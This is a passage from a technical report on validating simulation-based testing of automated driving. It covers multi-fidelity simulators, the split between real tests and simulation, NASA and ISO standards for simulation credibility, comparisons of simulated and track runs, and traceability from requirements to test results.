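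Missed failures are worse than false alarms because nobody looks at them again. Suppose the fast simulator runs 1,000 lane changes and reports 50 failures. Repeating those 50 in the detailed simulator takes about four and a half hours and removes the false alarms. Any missed failures are among the 950 passes, and repeating all of those takes three and a half days, so the fast simulator saves almost no time.

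False alarms do more damage when a program searches for failures. The program starts with random scenarios, scores how close each one came to a failure, and creates the next batch by combining and slightly changing the closest ones. If the fast simulator wrongly reports a near-collision, the program builds later batches around a problem that does not exist.

### Predicting whether two simulators will agree

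SimFusion chooses a simulator for each scenario in such a search. The researchers first ran 592 scenarios in both a fast and a detailed simulator and recorded whether the two verdicts matched. They used these pairs to train a classifier, a statistical model that estimates from a scenario's parameters, such as the car's speed and the pedestrian's distance, how likely the two verdicts are to match. If the estimate is above 0.8, the scenario runs in the fast simulator, and otherwise in the detailed one. With a higher threshold, the search would take more computing time and miss fewer failures. When a scenario failed in the fast simulator, the researchers reran it in the detailed one and counted the failure only if it occurred again.

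The researchers tested two driving systems. Autoware Mini, a compact open-source system that the University of Tartu runs on a Lexus, had to brake for a pedestrian and respond to a vehicle cutting in. The planner FrenetiX, which the Technical University of Munich uses in its research vehicle, had to change lanes on a highway. For comparison, the researchers also searched for failures with the fast simulator alone, with the detailed simulator alone, and with a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts the test result and skips the detailed simulation when the prediction looks certain. They ran each search six times. The table gives the average number of confirmed failures per search.

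| Scenario | Time per search | Fast only | Detailed only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 3 hours | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Cut-in | 2.5 hours | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Lane change | 6 hours | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

Overall, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as the detailed simulator alone, with 31% fewer detailed runs (3,085 instead of 4,500). It found 3.2 times as many in emergency braking but only 1.4 times as many in the cut-in. The fast simulator alone ran 3,675 cut-ins and found no failures that the detailed one confirmed.

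A high failure count can come from finding one problem many times, so the researchers also sorted similar failures into groups. In emergency braking, SimFusion found failures in 94% of the groups, and the detailed simulator alone found failures in 60%. However, SimFusion's failures were spread less evenly across the groups, so a larger share of them were probably near-duplicates.

In the cut-in, SimFusion found 38% more failures than the detailed simulator alone, even though it ran slightly fewer tests and each took about as long, so speed cannot explain the gain. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that each simulator leads the search through different scenarios, so a search that uses both finds more failures. They also compared SimFusion with a version that chose the simulator at random instead of using the classifier. SimFusion found 17% more failures than this random mixture for Autoware Mini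 and 22% more for the lane change, which they take as proof that the gain comes from the classifier. But the lane-change figure implies that the random mixture found about 36 failures, more than twice as many as the detailed simulator alone, so most of the gain there seems to come from using two simulators rather than from the classifier.

The paired runs also took time, 7.4 hours for Autoware Mini. Spread over six emergency-braking searches, they raise the average time per confirmed failure from 44 to 62 seconds, still less than the 142 seconds for the detailed simulator alone. For a single search, the average would be about 152 seconds, so the method saves time only if the same pairs serve at least two searches. A software update may change where the two simulators agree, so a developer with frequent releases might have to collect new pairs fairly often.

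### How far to trust the results

Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator and ran them for the first time in the detailed one. There, 20% of the emergency braking scenarios and 16% of the lane change scenarios failed. A developer looking for faults to fix can accept this, because a missed failure is no worse than an untested scenario. But passes in the fast simulator are poor evidence of safety. If a developer ran 4,000 of the 10,000 cut-in test cases only in the fast simulator, and 16% of the passes were wrong, up to 640 failures would be recorded as passes. The rate is probably lower in an ordinary catalogue, since a search concentrates on scenarios close to failure.

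Sorokin and colleagues report conflicting results on how often the fast and detailed simulators agreed. Their main text gives agreement on 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX, and says missed failures were much more common than false alarms. A footnote gives precision (the share of failures in the fast simulator that the detailed one confirmed) and recall (the share of failures in the detailed simulator that the fast one caught). These figures imply about 62% agreement for Autoware Mini and 78.5% for FrenetiX, the reverse of the main text. They also imply that false alarms were almost twice as common as missed failures for Autoware Mini and more than three times as common for FrenetiX. Swapping the two systems' names would reconcile the agreement rates but not the claims about which error is more common.

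The conflict affects how well the classifier appears to perform. In cross-validation, 74 to 80% of its predictions of agreement were correct. For whichever system has the 78.5% agreement rate, always predicting agreement would be correct about as often. On either reading, the fast simulator found at most about a quarter of the failures that the detailed one found.

The study treats the detailed simulator as the truth and uses no road data, so it cannot detect errors that both simulators share. If both leave out the half-second brake delay from the earlier example, they will agree on the close cut-in and both be wrong. CARLA, the detailed simulator for Autoware Mini, also ran in coarse steps of 0.15 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h moves 2.1 metres. The test counts as a failure if the moving car comes within one metre of the pedestrian, so the step size alone may decide some verdicts.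 Both driving systems run on real vehicles, so researchers could repeat some of the scenarios on a track.

Using more simulators removes some errors. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) describes MultiSim, which runs each scenario in several simulators during the search and favours failures that occur in all of them. In one example, a lane-keeping system on a 70-metre road with three curves stays in its lane in one simulator but leaves it in two others. On average, 70% of the failures that MultiSim found also occurred in the other simulators, compared with 47% for searches in a single simulator. The paper assumes that a failure in all three simulators is a true defect. This is reasonable when the alternative cause is a quirk of one simulator, but not when it is a simplification that all three share. The assumption also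 gives no assurance about scenarios that pass in all three.

Comparing simulators can still reveal faults in the driving software. *MultiDrive* (2025), the tool that SimFusion used to run the same lane changes in both simulators, exposed differences between the planned path and the path the car took. A developer can also vary the level of detail within one simulator. *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian optimization for simulation based autonomous driving systems testing* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Xing, 2026) used an algorithm to choose both the next scenario and how precisely to simulate it, which made the search up to 16.84% more cost-effective.

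### Using real tests to check the simulation

Part of the budget therefore has to go to the track or the road. Böde, Büker and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Splitting of Test and Simulation Cases*, calculated how large that part should be if real tests check the simulation model and simulations check the driving system. If no test fails, the probability that the real car meets its requirements is at least

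(1 − ε_s) · (1 − ε_w),

where ε_s is the highest failure rate that the simulated tests still leave possible, and ε_w is the largest share of real situations that the model may still get wrong. Both shrink as the number of tests grows, following the same formula as the crash-free miles. The confidence levels of the two estimates also multiply. The developer sets a safety level and an overall confidence, then looks for the number of simulations m and real tests n with the lowest total cost c_s · m + c_w · n, where c_s and c_w are the costs of one simulation and one real test.

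Suppose a manufacturer wants 95% confidence that its car handles at least 99% of cut-ins. It could allow 0.1% for failures in simulation and 0.9% for errors in the model, each with 97.5% confidence. This split requires 3,688 simulations and 409 real tests. Böde and colleagues use illustrative prices of €10 for a real kilometre and €0.10 for a simulated one. At one kilometre per test, the tests cost about €4,460. Testing the car directly takes 299 real cut-ins and costs €2,990.

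The split is more expensive for the first software version because the model has to meet a stricter limit than the car, with greater confidence. Other allowances would lower the cost but could not bring the number of real tests below 299. Over two versions, the split is cheaper in total if the model contains only the surroundings and not the driving system. The manufacturer can then reuse the model for the second version and pay only €369 for new simulations, while direct testing costs another €2,990.

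Böde and colleagues put the potential saving at about 90%, relative to an earlier estimate of several hundred million kilometres for purely real testing. But their own formula yields no saving for a single system tested to the same limits, so the saving has to come from sharing one validated model among several systems or versions.

Their test of the model is also lenient. They describe three possible standards and use the weakest for simplicity. It requires only that the simulation can reproduce every recorded real situation, not that it does so as often as those situations occur. Suppose one in a thousand real cut-ins is closer than 10 metres, but only one in a million simulated ones is. The model would still pass, and the driving system might then pass thousands of simulated cut-ins without encountering a close one.

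Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, a study led by the chip maker NVIDIA, use real tests differently. They run the same scenarios in reality and in simulation, measure how closely the results move together, and use a large number of additional simulations to sharpen the estimate of real performance. With n paired scenarios, k additional simulations and a correlation ρ between simulated and real results, the estimate is as precise as one from

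n / (1 − ρ² · k / (k + n))

real tests. Suppose a developer has 100 paired runs and 900 additional simulations. At a correlation of 0.9, they are worth about 369 real runs, and at 0.7 only about 179.

An inaccurate simulator does less harm here than in the scheme of Böde and colleagues. If it makes every stop two metres too short, the paired runs reveal the error and the calculation corrects for it. If its results are unrelated to reality, the developer gains nothing but does not get a falsely good estimate. However, the extra simulations have to cover the same mixture of scenarios as the real runs. The method estimates averages, such as the mean distance left after a cut-in, and Luo and colleagues note that developers have to examine rare, severe outcomes and known weaknesses separately.

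### Cross-checking proof, simulation and physical tests

These calculations give the number of real tests but not which ones would be most informative. The "corroborative" approach helps with that choice. Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, developed it for a robot that hands an object to a person. They checked the same requirements with three methods:

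- A model checker, a program that examines every possible course of events in a simplified mathematical model, gave complete coverage with little realism.
- Simulations with the robot's actual code included more physical detail but covered only a sample of situations.
- Experiments with the real robot and human volunteers were the most realistic, but the researchers could run only a few.

When the methods gave different answers, the researchers looked for a mistake in the mathematical model, the simulator or the wording of the requirement. They corrected it and repeated the checks until the results agreed.

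For the cut-in, a proof could cover every gap of at least 20 metres and every speed difference up to 10 metres per second. It would show that at least 2 metres remain if full braking starts within 0.97 seconds. Simulations could then test whether the software keeps to that time in dense traffic, and track tests could measure the delay of the real brakes. If the total delay on the track were 1.05 seconds, only 1.2 metres would remain. The proof would still be correct, but its assumption would be false, and the engineers would have to change the requirement or the car.

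In *Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process*, Schwammberger, Harper and colleagues (2022) plan to apply the approach to automated cars. They translate rules from the British Highway Code, such as waiting for a safe gap before joining a road, into logical formulas for proofs and automatic checks on simulation data. A proof usually covers a single rule, while the checks can cover several in one simulation run, such as whether a car turning left signals, gives way to a pedestrian and stays behind a cyclist. The paper presents a plan without results and leaves integrating physical tests for later, although they stress that simulations have to be checked against physical data.

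In the philosopher Karl Popper's stricter sense of "corroborate", a result gains support only when a serious attempt to refute it has failed. By that standard, simulations should concentrate on the limits of a proof's assumptions and on situations where two rules conflict. Track tests can be chosen the same way. A cut-in at exactly 20 metres with hot brakes could refute the proof's assumption about braking, while another comfortable run at 40 metres would add very little.

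## Checking that a simulation is accurate enough for its use

If a track test shows that the brakes respond later than a proof assumed, every simulation with the same assumption is also wrong. Engineers need to find such errors before anyone relies on the simulation results. Validating the simulations also gives them the validity domains they need to choose a test bench.

NASA has had rules for checking whether a simulation is accurate enough for its use since 2008, written partly in response to the investigation of the Columbia space shuttle accident. The current edition, *Standard for Models and Simulations* (NASA-STD-7009B, 2024), covers models of every kind. Its sequence of steps also suits automated driving.

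### From the intended use to the validity domain

Developers begin by writing down what the simulation is for. NASA asks them to state which parts of reality the model covers, what results it should produce, under what conditions to validate it and what decision it will inform. For the cut-in, the statement might be: "The simulation computes the smallest gap after cut-ins on dry asphalt with speed differences of up to 10 metres per second. We use it to choose software versions for track testing."

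The decision that a simulation supports determines how thorough the checks have to be. If every chosen version goes on to the track, testing there will probably reveal a wrong pass in simulation, but if the result goes straight into the safety case, no later step will catch the mistake. NASA therefore rates each use by how bad a wrong decision would be and how much the decision depends on the simulation. Developers should also set the acceptance criteria, such as the tolerances for the brake model, before they see the results, because afterwards they may be tempted to call any error acceptable.

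The next step is to check the code. Developers test each part of the simulator like any other software and repeat the old tests after every change, including a change of compiler or computer. They also have to check the numerical accuracy, because a simulator moves the car in small time steps and the size of the steps affects the answer. A car that brakes from 20 metres per second at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. A simple program that lowers the speed at the start of each step and then moves the car at that speed gives 24.0 metres with steps of 0.1 seconds and 24.5 metres with steps of 0.05 seconds. Halving the step halves the error, so a developer who doesn't know the exact answer can estimate it from the two runs. They differ by half a metre, so the finer one is about half a metre short.

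Engineers have to check the error from the time step before comparing the simulation with a real car. Otherwise, if the simulated car stops too early, they may weaken the brake model to make the results match. The match would hold only near the test speed, because the error from the time step grows more slowly with speed than the error from the brake model.

Engineers then validate each model separately. They first check whether it includes the right effects, and under NASA's rules a model that fails this check gets no credit for matching measurements. A brake model without temperature, for example, can match any number of stops with cold brakes. Engineers then compare the model with measurements, which should not be the ones they used to set its parameters. The measurements need checking too. If a speed sensor reads 2% too high, a deceleration calculated from speed and stopping distance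 comes out 4% too high, or 8.3 instead of 8 metres per second squared. That error alone is more than half the tolerance of 0.5. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* also includes the track's measuring equipment and view-blocking obstacles among the tools that need validation.

Engineers check the coupled models next, as in the third step of the method by Steimle and colleagues, because connecting accurate models can add errors. A steering controller that receives the car's position a tenth of a second late corrects an error that has already changed, so the simulated car may weave even if both models are accurate. Errors can also cancel out. Suppose the brake model leaves out a delay of 0.1 seconds, but the data exchange between the models adds 0.1 seconds, so the simulated car stops in the right place. If a developer then speeds up the data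 exchange, the car stops 2 metres too early from 20 metres per second. To find both errors, engineers would have had to test the brake model separately as well as the complete simulation.

Engineers also have to state how uncertain the comparisons are. Suppose ten track stops give an average deceleration of 7.6 metres per second squared with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the model gives 8.0. The difference of 0.4 is within the tolerance, but the upper 95% confidence limit on the true difference is 0.52, which is outside it. With fifteen stops and the same average and spread, the limit falls to 0.49 and the model passes.

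NASA's minimum condition for agreement is weaker, requiring only that the uncertainty ranges of the simulation and the measurements overlap, so a model can pass because the measurements are poor. With three stops, the 95% range for the average would stretch from 7.1 to 8.1 and include the model's value of 8.0. With ten stops, it would run from 7.5 to 7.7, and the same model would fail. If the whole range has to meet a tolerance, as in the calculation with fifteen stops, taking more measurements makes a sufficiently accurate model more likely to pass.

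Running a simulation more often does not reduce the uncertainty about whether it matches reality. If the simulated brakes are too strong, a thousand simulated stops will give a precise but wrong result. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the figure for this uncertainty separate from the figure for the scatter between runs. If nobody can estimate the uncertainty, NASA requires the report to state this plainly.

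NASA defines a simulation's validity domain as the region that encloses all the points where model and measurements agreed, and each output can have its own. For example, a simulation may be valid for stopping distance up to 30 metres per second but for the car's position in the lane only up to 20. NASA allows results from outside the domain if they carry a warning that states the limit, how far the run exceeded it and what this probably means for the result. Steimle and colleagues discard such results. Discarding them seems safer for pass/fail verdicts, since a warning can easily get lost when someone copies the verdict into a summary.

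A change to the driving software, a model or the car can make some of these comparisons obsolete. New tyres, for instance, affect the braking results but not the comparison of camera images. A simulator update can improve accuracy in some conditions and reduce it in others. Lambertenghi and colleagues propose experiments that compare a targeted re-check with a complete one and count the wrong verdicts that the targeted one misses. Nora Harlammert, a consultant at the test equipment maker dSpace, told the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International that model validation needs its own additional V-cycle. The left arm of that cycle would contain requirements for the simulation, which engineers write alongside those for the product.

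### Comparing a simulated run with a track run

Engineers can compare two runs in three ways. They can calculate how much a quantity, such as the gap between the cars, differs at each moment and report the largest or average difference. They can compare a single safety measure, such as the smallest gap. Or they can compare the pass/fail verdicts. These methods can give different answers about the same pair of runs.

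In one example, a car cuts in 20 metres ahead of an automated car, travelling 10 metres per second slower. Full braking starts 0.95 seconds after the other car crosses the lane marking in simulation, and after 0.98 seconds on the track, where the brakes respond slightly later. In both runs, the automated car then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. Its position is the same in both runs for almost a second, and then the difference grows to 0.3 metres by the time the two cars' speeds match. The average difference up to that point is about 9 centimetres over 70 metres of travel, so the two runs would look the same on a graph.

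The smallest gap is 2.17 metres in simulation and 1.87 metres on the track. The requirement is 2 metres, so the simulated car passes and the real one fails. If the other car instead cuts in at 40 metres and the software brakes gently, the gap is 15 metres in simulation and 12 metres on the track.

| Cut-in at | Smallest gap, simulated | Smallest gap, track | Largest error | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
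| 20 m | 2.17 m | 1.87 m | 0.3 m | Pass in simulation, fail on the track |
| 40 m | 15 m | 12 m | 3 m | Pass in both |

The second simulation has ten times the trajectory error of the first, but it gives the correct test result. A limit on trajectory error alone, say half a metre, would accept the first simulation, which gives the wrong result, and reject the second.

Engineers can allow for simulation error by tightening the pass criterion. If the required gap is 2.0 metres and track comparisons show that the simulated gap is up to 0.3 metres too large, a simulated gap of at least 2.3 metres supports a pass. A result between 2.0 and 2.3 metres is inconclusive, which makes the test case a good candidate for a track test. Some of these cases will turn out to be harmless, so Lambertenghi and colleagues advise also reporting the additional false alarms that a tighter criterion causes.

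A single agreement rate can also mislead. Suppose a developer runs 100 cut-ins both in simulation and on the track, with these results:

| | Pass on the track | Fail on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Pass in simulation | 90 | 5 |
| Fail in simulation | 3 | 2 |

The simulation found only two of the seven real failures, although its verdicts matched the track results in 92 of 100 cases. A program that always printed "pass" would have matched them in 93. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore ask for the full table of simulation and track verdicts, with separate figures for routine scenarios and for those close to the limit.

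### The same scenarios with a real car

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, made such a comparison with a full-size car. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction where a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and then walks on. They built a detailed virtual copy of a test site in Concord, California, and connected it to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. They ran 1,294 simulated tests, varying when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating and how long the hesitation lasted. They counted a run as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other, which happened in 2% of the tests.

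The researchers picked seven of these test cases for the track: two unsafe, three safe but close to unsafe ones, and two clearly safe. A Lincoln MKZ running Apollo then made 23 runs across the seven cases, with a pedestrian dummy on a moving platform.

| Verdict in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (2 test cases) | 8 | 5 (62.5%) | 3 |
| Safe (5 test cases) | 15 | 1 | 14 (93.3%) |

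Simulation clearly helped find dangerous tests, since track tests picked at random from a set in which 2% are unsafe would probably have included no unsafe ones. But the two rates are rough: even if all the runs were independent, five out of eight would fit a true rate anywhere between 24% and 91%, and 14 out of 15 a rate between 68% and almost 100%. The rates also do not apply to ordinary traffic, because the researchers selected the cases deliberately.

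The one unsafe run among the supposedly safe cases was a very near miss, with a smallest distance of 1.94 metres on the track compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. Two other track runs of the same test case gave 5.73 and 6.36 metres, close to the simulated value. A developer who had run this test only once on the track might therefore have judged the simulation either excellent or useless, depending on the run. Another test case had a simulated distance of 4.78 metres, but its five track runs gave values from 3.4 to 14.4 metres.

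Part of this scatter arose on the track because the platform could not start the dummy automatically at the right moment, so a person pressed the button when a countdown ended. The safety measure, the smallest distance between the dummy and the car's centre, also did not reliably show whether there had been a collision. The only run in which the car hit the dummy had a smallest distance of 2.06 metres, and two runs with smaller distances ended without a collision. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre but its side is only 0.95 metres away, so the same distance can mean a crash in front of the car and a comfortable gap beside it.

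To remove the timing errors of the track tests, Fremont and colleagues took the pedestrian's recorded movements from four track runs and re-simulated each run five times. They used two measures to compare the simulated and recorded trajectories. The Skorokhod metric allows one trajectory to shift and stretch in time, then takes the larger of the biggest time shift in seconds and the biggest remaining distance in metres. Two identical drives that start a second apart therefore have a distance of 1, although at 30 metres per second the cars are 30 metres apart at any given moment. Dynamic time warping also allows stretching, but averages the mismatch over the whole trajectory.

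| Comparison | Worst mismatch (Skorokhod) | Average mismatch (time warping) |
|---|---|---|
| Track run with its simulations | 5.1 to 10.9 | 0.9 to 1.4 |
| Simulations of the same run with each other | 1.1 to 3.7 | 0.2 to 0.4 |

Even with the same pedestrian movements, the simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not properly model a slight uphill slope. The simulations also differed from each other. Because the simulator is deterministic, the variation must have come from Apollo or from its connection to the simulator. Fremont and colleagues concluded that the simulation was good enough to find test cases but not to guarantee anything about the real car.

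The researchers also looked for the causes of the six unsafe track runs. In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In four other runs, it kept switching between yielding and driving on, and in the remaining run it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The researchers diagnosed these failures from the track recordings and do not report whether the simulated car failed for the same reasons. A simulation can correctly predict a failure by accident. For example, if the simulated car hits the pedestrian because of bad planning, but the real car does so because its lidar missed the pedestrian, fixing the planner will prevent only the simulated collision.

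Such experiments take a lot of labor. Eight people needed half a day to set up the track and another half a day for about 25 runs, and the work covered one scenario at one junction at under 30 miles per hour. The experiments also used Apollo 3.5, which was more than a year old when the paper appeared, because the car's computer could not run a newer version.

Much of the later work uses cheaper vehicles. *Mind the Gap!* (2021), by Stocco and colleagues, compared a small-scale car with its virtual copy. It examined whether driving behaviour and failures carry over, and whether signs of uncertainty in simulation can show which physical tests a developer may skip. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, this and later work shows that failures transfer only partially to the physical vehicle. A small car has real sensors and motors, but the different stopping errors of the simulated and model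 trucks at the loading dock suggest that its results do not automatically apply to a full-size car.

### Why sensor models are hardest to validate

A camera model is harder to check than a brake model, which produces one curve that engineers can compare with a real curve measured using ordinary equipment. A camera model produces millions of numbers per image. Most differences between a real and a simulated image have no effect on the driving software, and there is no obvious tolerance for them. Because images that look right can still cause errors in a neural network, engineers have to compare the network's outputs on real and simulated images, and repeat the comparison after each retraining.

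Recreating the measured scene is difficult too. A simulated braking test needs the car's speed and the road's slope and grip, while a simulated radar test needs the shape, material and position of everything that reflects the radar's waves. These waves are about 4 millimetres long, and the echoes from two parts of a car can strengthen or cancel each other, so moving one part about a millimetre closer to the radar can turn a strong combined echo into a weak one. No one can measure a whole street that precisely, so a simulated echo will almost never match the real one point by point. When they differ, engineers also have to find out whether the error is in the sensor model or the virtual scene.

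Engineers therefore compare statistics, such as how often the radar misses a car at a given distance, but they have to choose the right ones. The earlier radar model that loses 2% of objects at random has the right miss rate but would fail a comparison of how long the misses last. Checking rare effects also takes a lot of data. If a lorry's echo hides a car in one cut-in out of a thousand, engineers need about 3,000 recorded cut-ins, by the same formula as before, to be 95% sure of seeing this effect at least once.

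Much of this data comes from recordings. These suit comparisons of single images or echoes, but they cannot validate a complete simulated drive because they do not change when the car brakes. Engineers also need measurements in rain, fog and spray. Some researchers produce these conditions in special chambers, but only three of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed used one. Among the studies reviewed, 56 dealt with cameras alone, 23 with lidar alone and 10 with radar alone.

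Researchers at Waymo and elsewhere also build simulators from neural networks that generate camera images and other sensor data. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest checking four things that a match with a recording does not prove: whether the images are right from new viewpoints, whether other road users react plausibly, whether objects stay consistent over time, and whether the different sensors agree. If a generated car appeared in the camera images but not in the lidar data, the simulation would test how the software handles a broken sensor, which the engineer probably did not intend.

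### What 235 studies leave open

For their October 2026 review, Lambertenghi and colleagues searched a database of scientific publications for research on the gap between simulation and reality. They kept 235 of the 4,195 publications they found, selecting those that measure or reduce the gap in testing. Of these, 76% try to reduce it, and 94% report some kind of validation or measurement.

These figures sound reassuring, but they are less so once one looks at what the studies measured. The reviewers distinguish four families of metrics:

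| Family of metrics | Example | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and perception | Share of cars that the detector finds | 107 |
| Driving behaviour | Difference in speed or path | 96 |
| Vehicle dynamics | Difference in acceleration | 37 |
| Safety outcomes | Collisions, time to collision | 34 |

Only 61 studies use metrics from two or more families, nine from three or more, and three from all four. Only eight report how often a test fails (the pass/fail rate) or how often the system has to hand over control (the disengagement rate).

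Even the 61 studies do not show which simulation errors matter for a verdict. An error matters only if it changes what the car does enough to turn a pass into a fail or the reverse. Suppose researchers make simulated rain more realistic and report that the images look more like real ones and that the car's speed is closer to the real speed. They have used two families of metrics, but nobody knows whether any verdict changed, and if they improved the tyre model at the same time, that could explain the speed. The reviewers did not record how many studies trace an error to the verdict, so the number may be larger or smaller than 61 would suggest.

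An experiment that could settle the question would use the same driving software, scenarios and pass/fail criterion in simulation and reality, change one error at a time and count how many verdicts change. Sagmeister and colleagues came close with their race car, but they measured the distance from the planned line and had no pass/fail criterion. The answer also depends on the scenarios chosen. In the example above, a delay of 0.03 seconds changes the verdict for the cut-in at 20 metres but would not change it at 40 metres.

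Other researchers can rarely fill the gap by reanalysing the data, because 188 of the 235 studies released no data, code or similar material. The review covers only peer-reviewed papers in English from 2018 onwards. Manufacturers may know more from their own tests than they publish.

### Standards for qualifying simulations

On 7 October 2026, ISO (2026) published ISO/PAS 34506, *Qualification of virtual test environments*, the first international standard for checking complete simulation environments. Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick and Benoit Anctil of Transport Canada, the Canadian transport ministry, led the work, and the ministry funded the underlying research. The University of Warwick's *Test environment* page lists the credibility of virtual environments and how to combine safety evidence from different environments among the group's research topics.

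Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* describes how the standard qualifies a simulation environment at three levels: performance, development process and usage. For the cut-in simulation, performance would concern how well the simulated gaps match those on the track. The development process would cover how the team tests and documents changes, such as a faster data exchange, and usage would cover whether engineers run the simulation only for scenarios it suits. All three are necessary, because an accurate simulator can give wrong results for a wet road if the team validated it on a dry one, and a careful team can still build an inaccurate simulator.

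The standard applies to closed-loop simulations and to open-loop ones, in which the car's actions do not affect its later inputs. A draft from March 2026 gave MiL and SiL as examples. The standard does not cover the validation of individual models, such as those for sensors or vehicle dynamics, or the performance of the driving system. A manufacturer therefore cannot use it to show that a radar model is accurate, which is the hardest part of the work. The manufacturer can use it to show that the complete simulation environment is fit for purpose, which may help with the evidence that regulators require.

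NASA's standard covers more kinds of simulation and demands less of the result. It contains 43 requirements, most of them for records. Engineers score the model on five factors: the origin of its data, verification, validation, technical review and the management of its development. They score each set of results on six more:

- how well the use matches what the model is for
- the origin of the inputs
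- the uncertainty
- how sensitive the results are to changes in the inputs
- technical review
- the management of the work

Each score runs from 0, for insufficient evidence, to 4. Engineers have to meet every condition for a score, with no partial credit.

For validation, a brake model that matches measurements from an earlier car would score 2. To reach 3, it has to match the new car in a representative environment, such as a proving ground, over a significant part of the conditions the car will drive in. A score of 4 requires agreement in real operation, over the full range of conditions and for every output. A model compared with the new car only in gentle braking would stay at 2. NASA also accepts comparison with a more detailed model if that model has itself reached the same score. The single-track model in the Graz study of the lane-keeping system would therefore receive little credit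 until someone validated CarMaker for the same car.

NASA sets no minimum score, so each project decides which scores it needs, and engineers must report any shortfall to the decision-makers. A project can still use a poor simulation, but it cannot hide one weak factor behind ten strong ones, because every score appears separately. NASA's 2026 handbook for the 2024 edition gives further guidance on applying the rules.

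A manufacturer could use the two standards together, scoring its radar, brake and traffic models by NASA's method and then qualifying the complete environment under ISO/PAS 34506. Neither the published scope of the ISO standard nor NASA's rules set a limit on the error in the gap after a cut-in, so the manufacturer still has to derive that limit from its own requirement, as in the error budget for braking. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, a British developer of automated driving that contributed to the ISO standard, hopes the standard will develop further to cover the latest simulation methods.

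## Linking test results to requirements, and where the links break between companies

Measurements sometimes show, months after the tests, that a simulation model is accurate over a smaller range than its developer stated. Engineers then have to find every run that used the model, every requirement those runs supported and every claim in the safety case that rests on them. They can do this quickly if someone recorded the links when the tests ran. Otherwise they have to search old reports, ask colleagues or repeat the tests.

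### The chain from requirement to safety claim

For a single run of the cut-in, the chain consists of six records, each linked to the next.

| Record | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Wording, version and origin | Version 3: at least 2 metres remain after a cut-in at 20 metres |
| Scenario | Road, conditions, road users and parameter values | Dry highway, other car 10 m/s slower, gap of 20 metres |
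| Test case | Scenario, pass/fail criteria and the period in which they apply | The gap stays above 2 metres from the crossing until the speeds match |
| Test bench configuration | Versions of the software, models and hardware, with parameters and validity domains | Driving software 8.2, single-track model 4.1, valid up to 3 m/s² sideways |
| Result | Verdict, log and a check of the validity domains | Pass, smallest gap 2.7 metres, every model inside its domain |
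| Safety claim | A statement in the safety case and the results behind it | "The system avoids collisions in cut-ins from 20 metres" |

Each link has to identify the version as well as the item. If a test case links only to "the cut-in requirement" and the manufacturer later raises the minimum gap to 2.5 metres, a pass from before the change still appears valid. Engineers follow the links forward to find requirements without tests, and backward to find the requirement behind a doubtful result.

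A link is more useful if it also records the type of relation. Maro, Steghöfer and Staron (2018), in *Software Traceability in the Automotive Domain*, contrast "related to" links, which can join anything to anything, with "tested by" links, which can only join a requirement to a test. With "tested by" links, a program can list all requirements that have no test. Valdivia, Timmermanns and colleagues (2022), in *Concept for Function-to-Simulation Continuity*, chose untyped links for their research project because they mainly wanted to show that a relation exists. Untyped links take less work but make automatic checks weaker. Even with typed links, these checks only find missing links. If somebody links the cut-in requirement to a lane-keeping test by mistake, the program reports that the requirement has a test.

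Turning a scenario into a test case is hard. For *Thirty-One Challenges in Testing Automated Vehicles*, Beringhoff, Greenyer and colleagues (2022) interviewed 13 experts, ten from industry and three from research institutes, about testing level 4 systems. One expert said their team was stuck on how scenarios and test cases relate. Test cases for HiL benches traditionally describe signals, such as a brake command that must follow a radar message within 0.6 seconds, while scenarios describe traffic. Before the two can be meaningfully linked, someone has to work out which signals a cut-in at 20 metres produces.

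A link from test case to result can also be wrong because the car's own driving changes the test situation. Eleven of the 13 experts mentioned the difficulty of bringing about the intended situation when the car drives itself. Suppose the system detects the other car drifting towards the marking and slows down early, so that the gap is 26 metres at the crossing instead of 20. The run is then recorded as a pass for 20 metres, although nobody has tested that gap. The result therefore has to include the values the run reached as well as those the test case specified.

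Engineers rarely have time to fill in long forms, so some have tried to find the smallest useful record. *Traceability and Support of Simulation & Modeling using SSP-Traceability Layered Standard* (Heinkel, Vandamme and colleagues, 2025) lists ten items for each simulation task. Software can supply five of them: the project that ordered the simulation, the name of the task, the item under test, and the versions of the model and the simulator. A person has to enter the other five, which are the objective, the quality criterion, and whether the task, the objective and the required credibility were achieved. Heinkel and colleagues note that simulations often have no traceable connection to the project that ordered them. Even when the results are sound, nobody can tell which requirement they support.

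### What ISO 26262 and Automotive SPICE require

Companies record these links largely because two standards call for them. One is ISO 26262, which, according to Maro and colleagues, calls for a chain from each hazard to a safety goal, then to the safety requirements, the design, the code and the tests. Every item needs a unique identifier and a version. Under Part 8, the test report should also identify the configuration of the test environment.

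Automotive SPICE is a process standard for car software and electronics. Assessors use it to rate how well a company carries out each development step, and manufacturers often demand a certain rating from their suppliers. The standard requires "vertical" links down the left arm of the V, from requirement through architecture to code, and "horizontal" links across to the tests. Change requests need links to everything they affect. Version 4.0, published in 2023, also calls for links between each test and its results.

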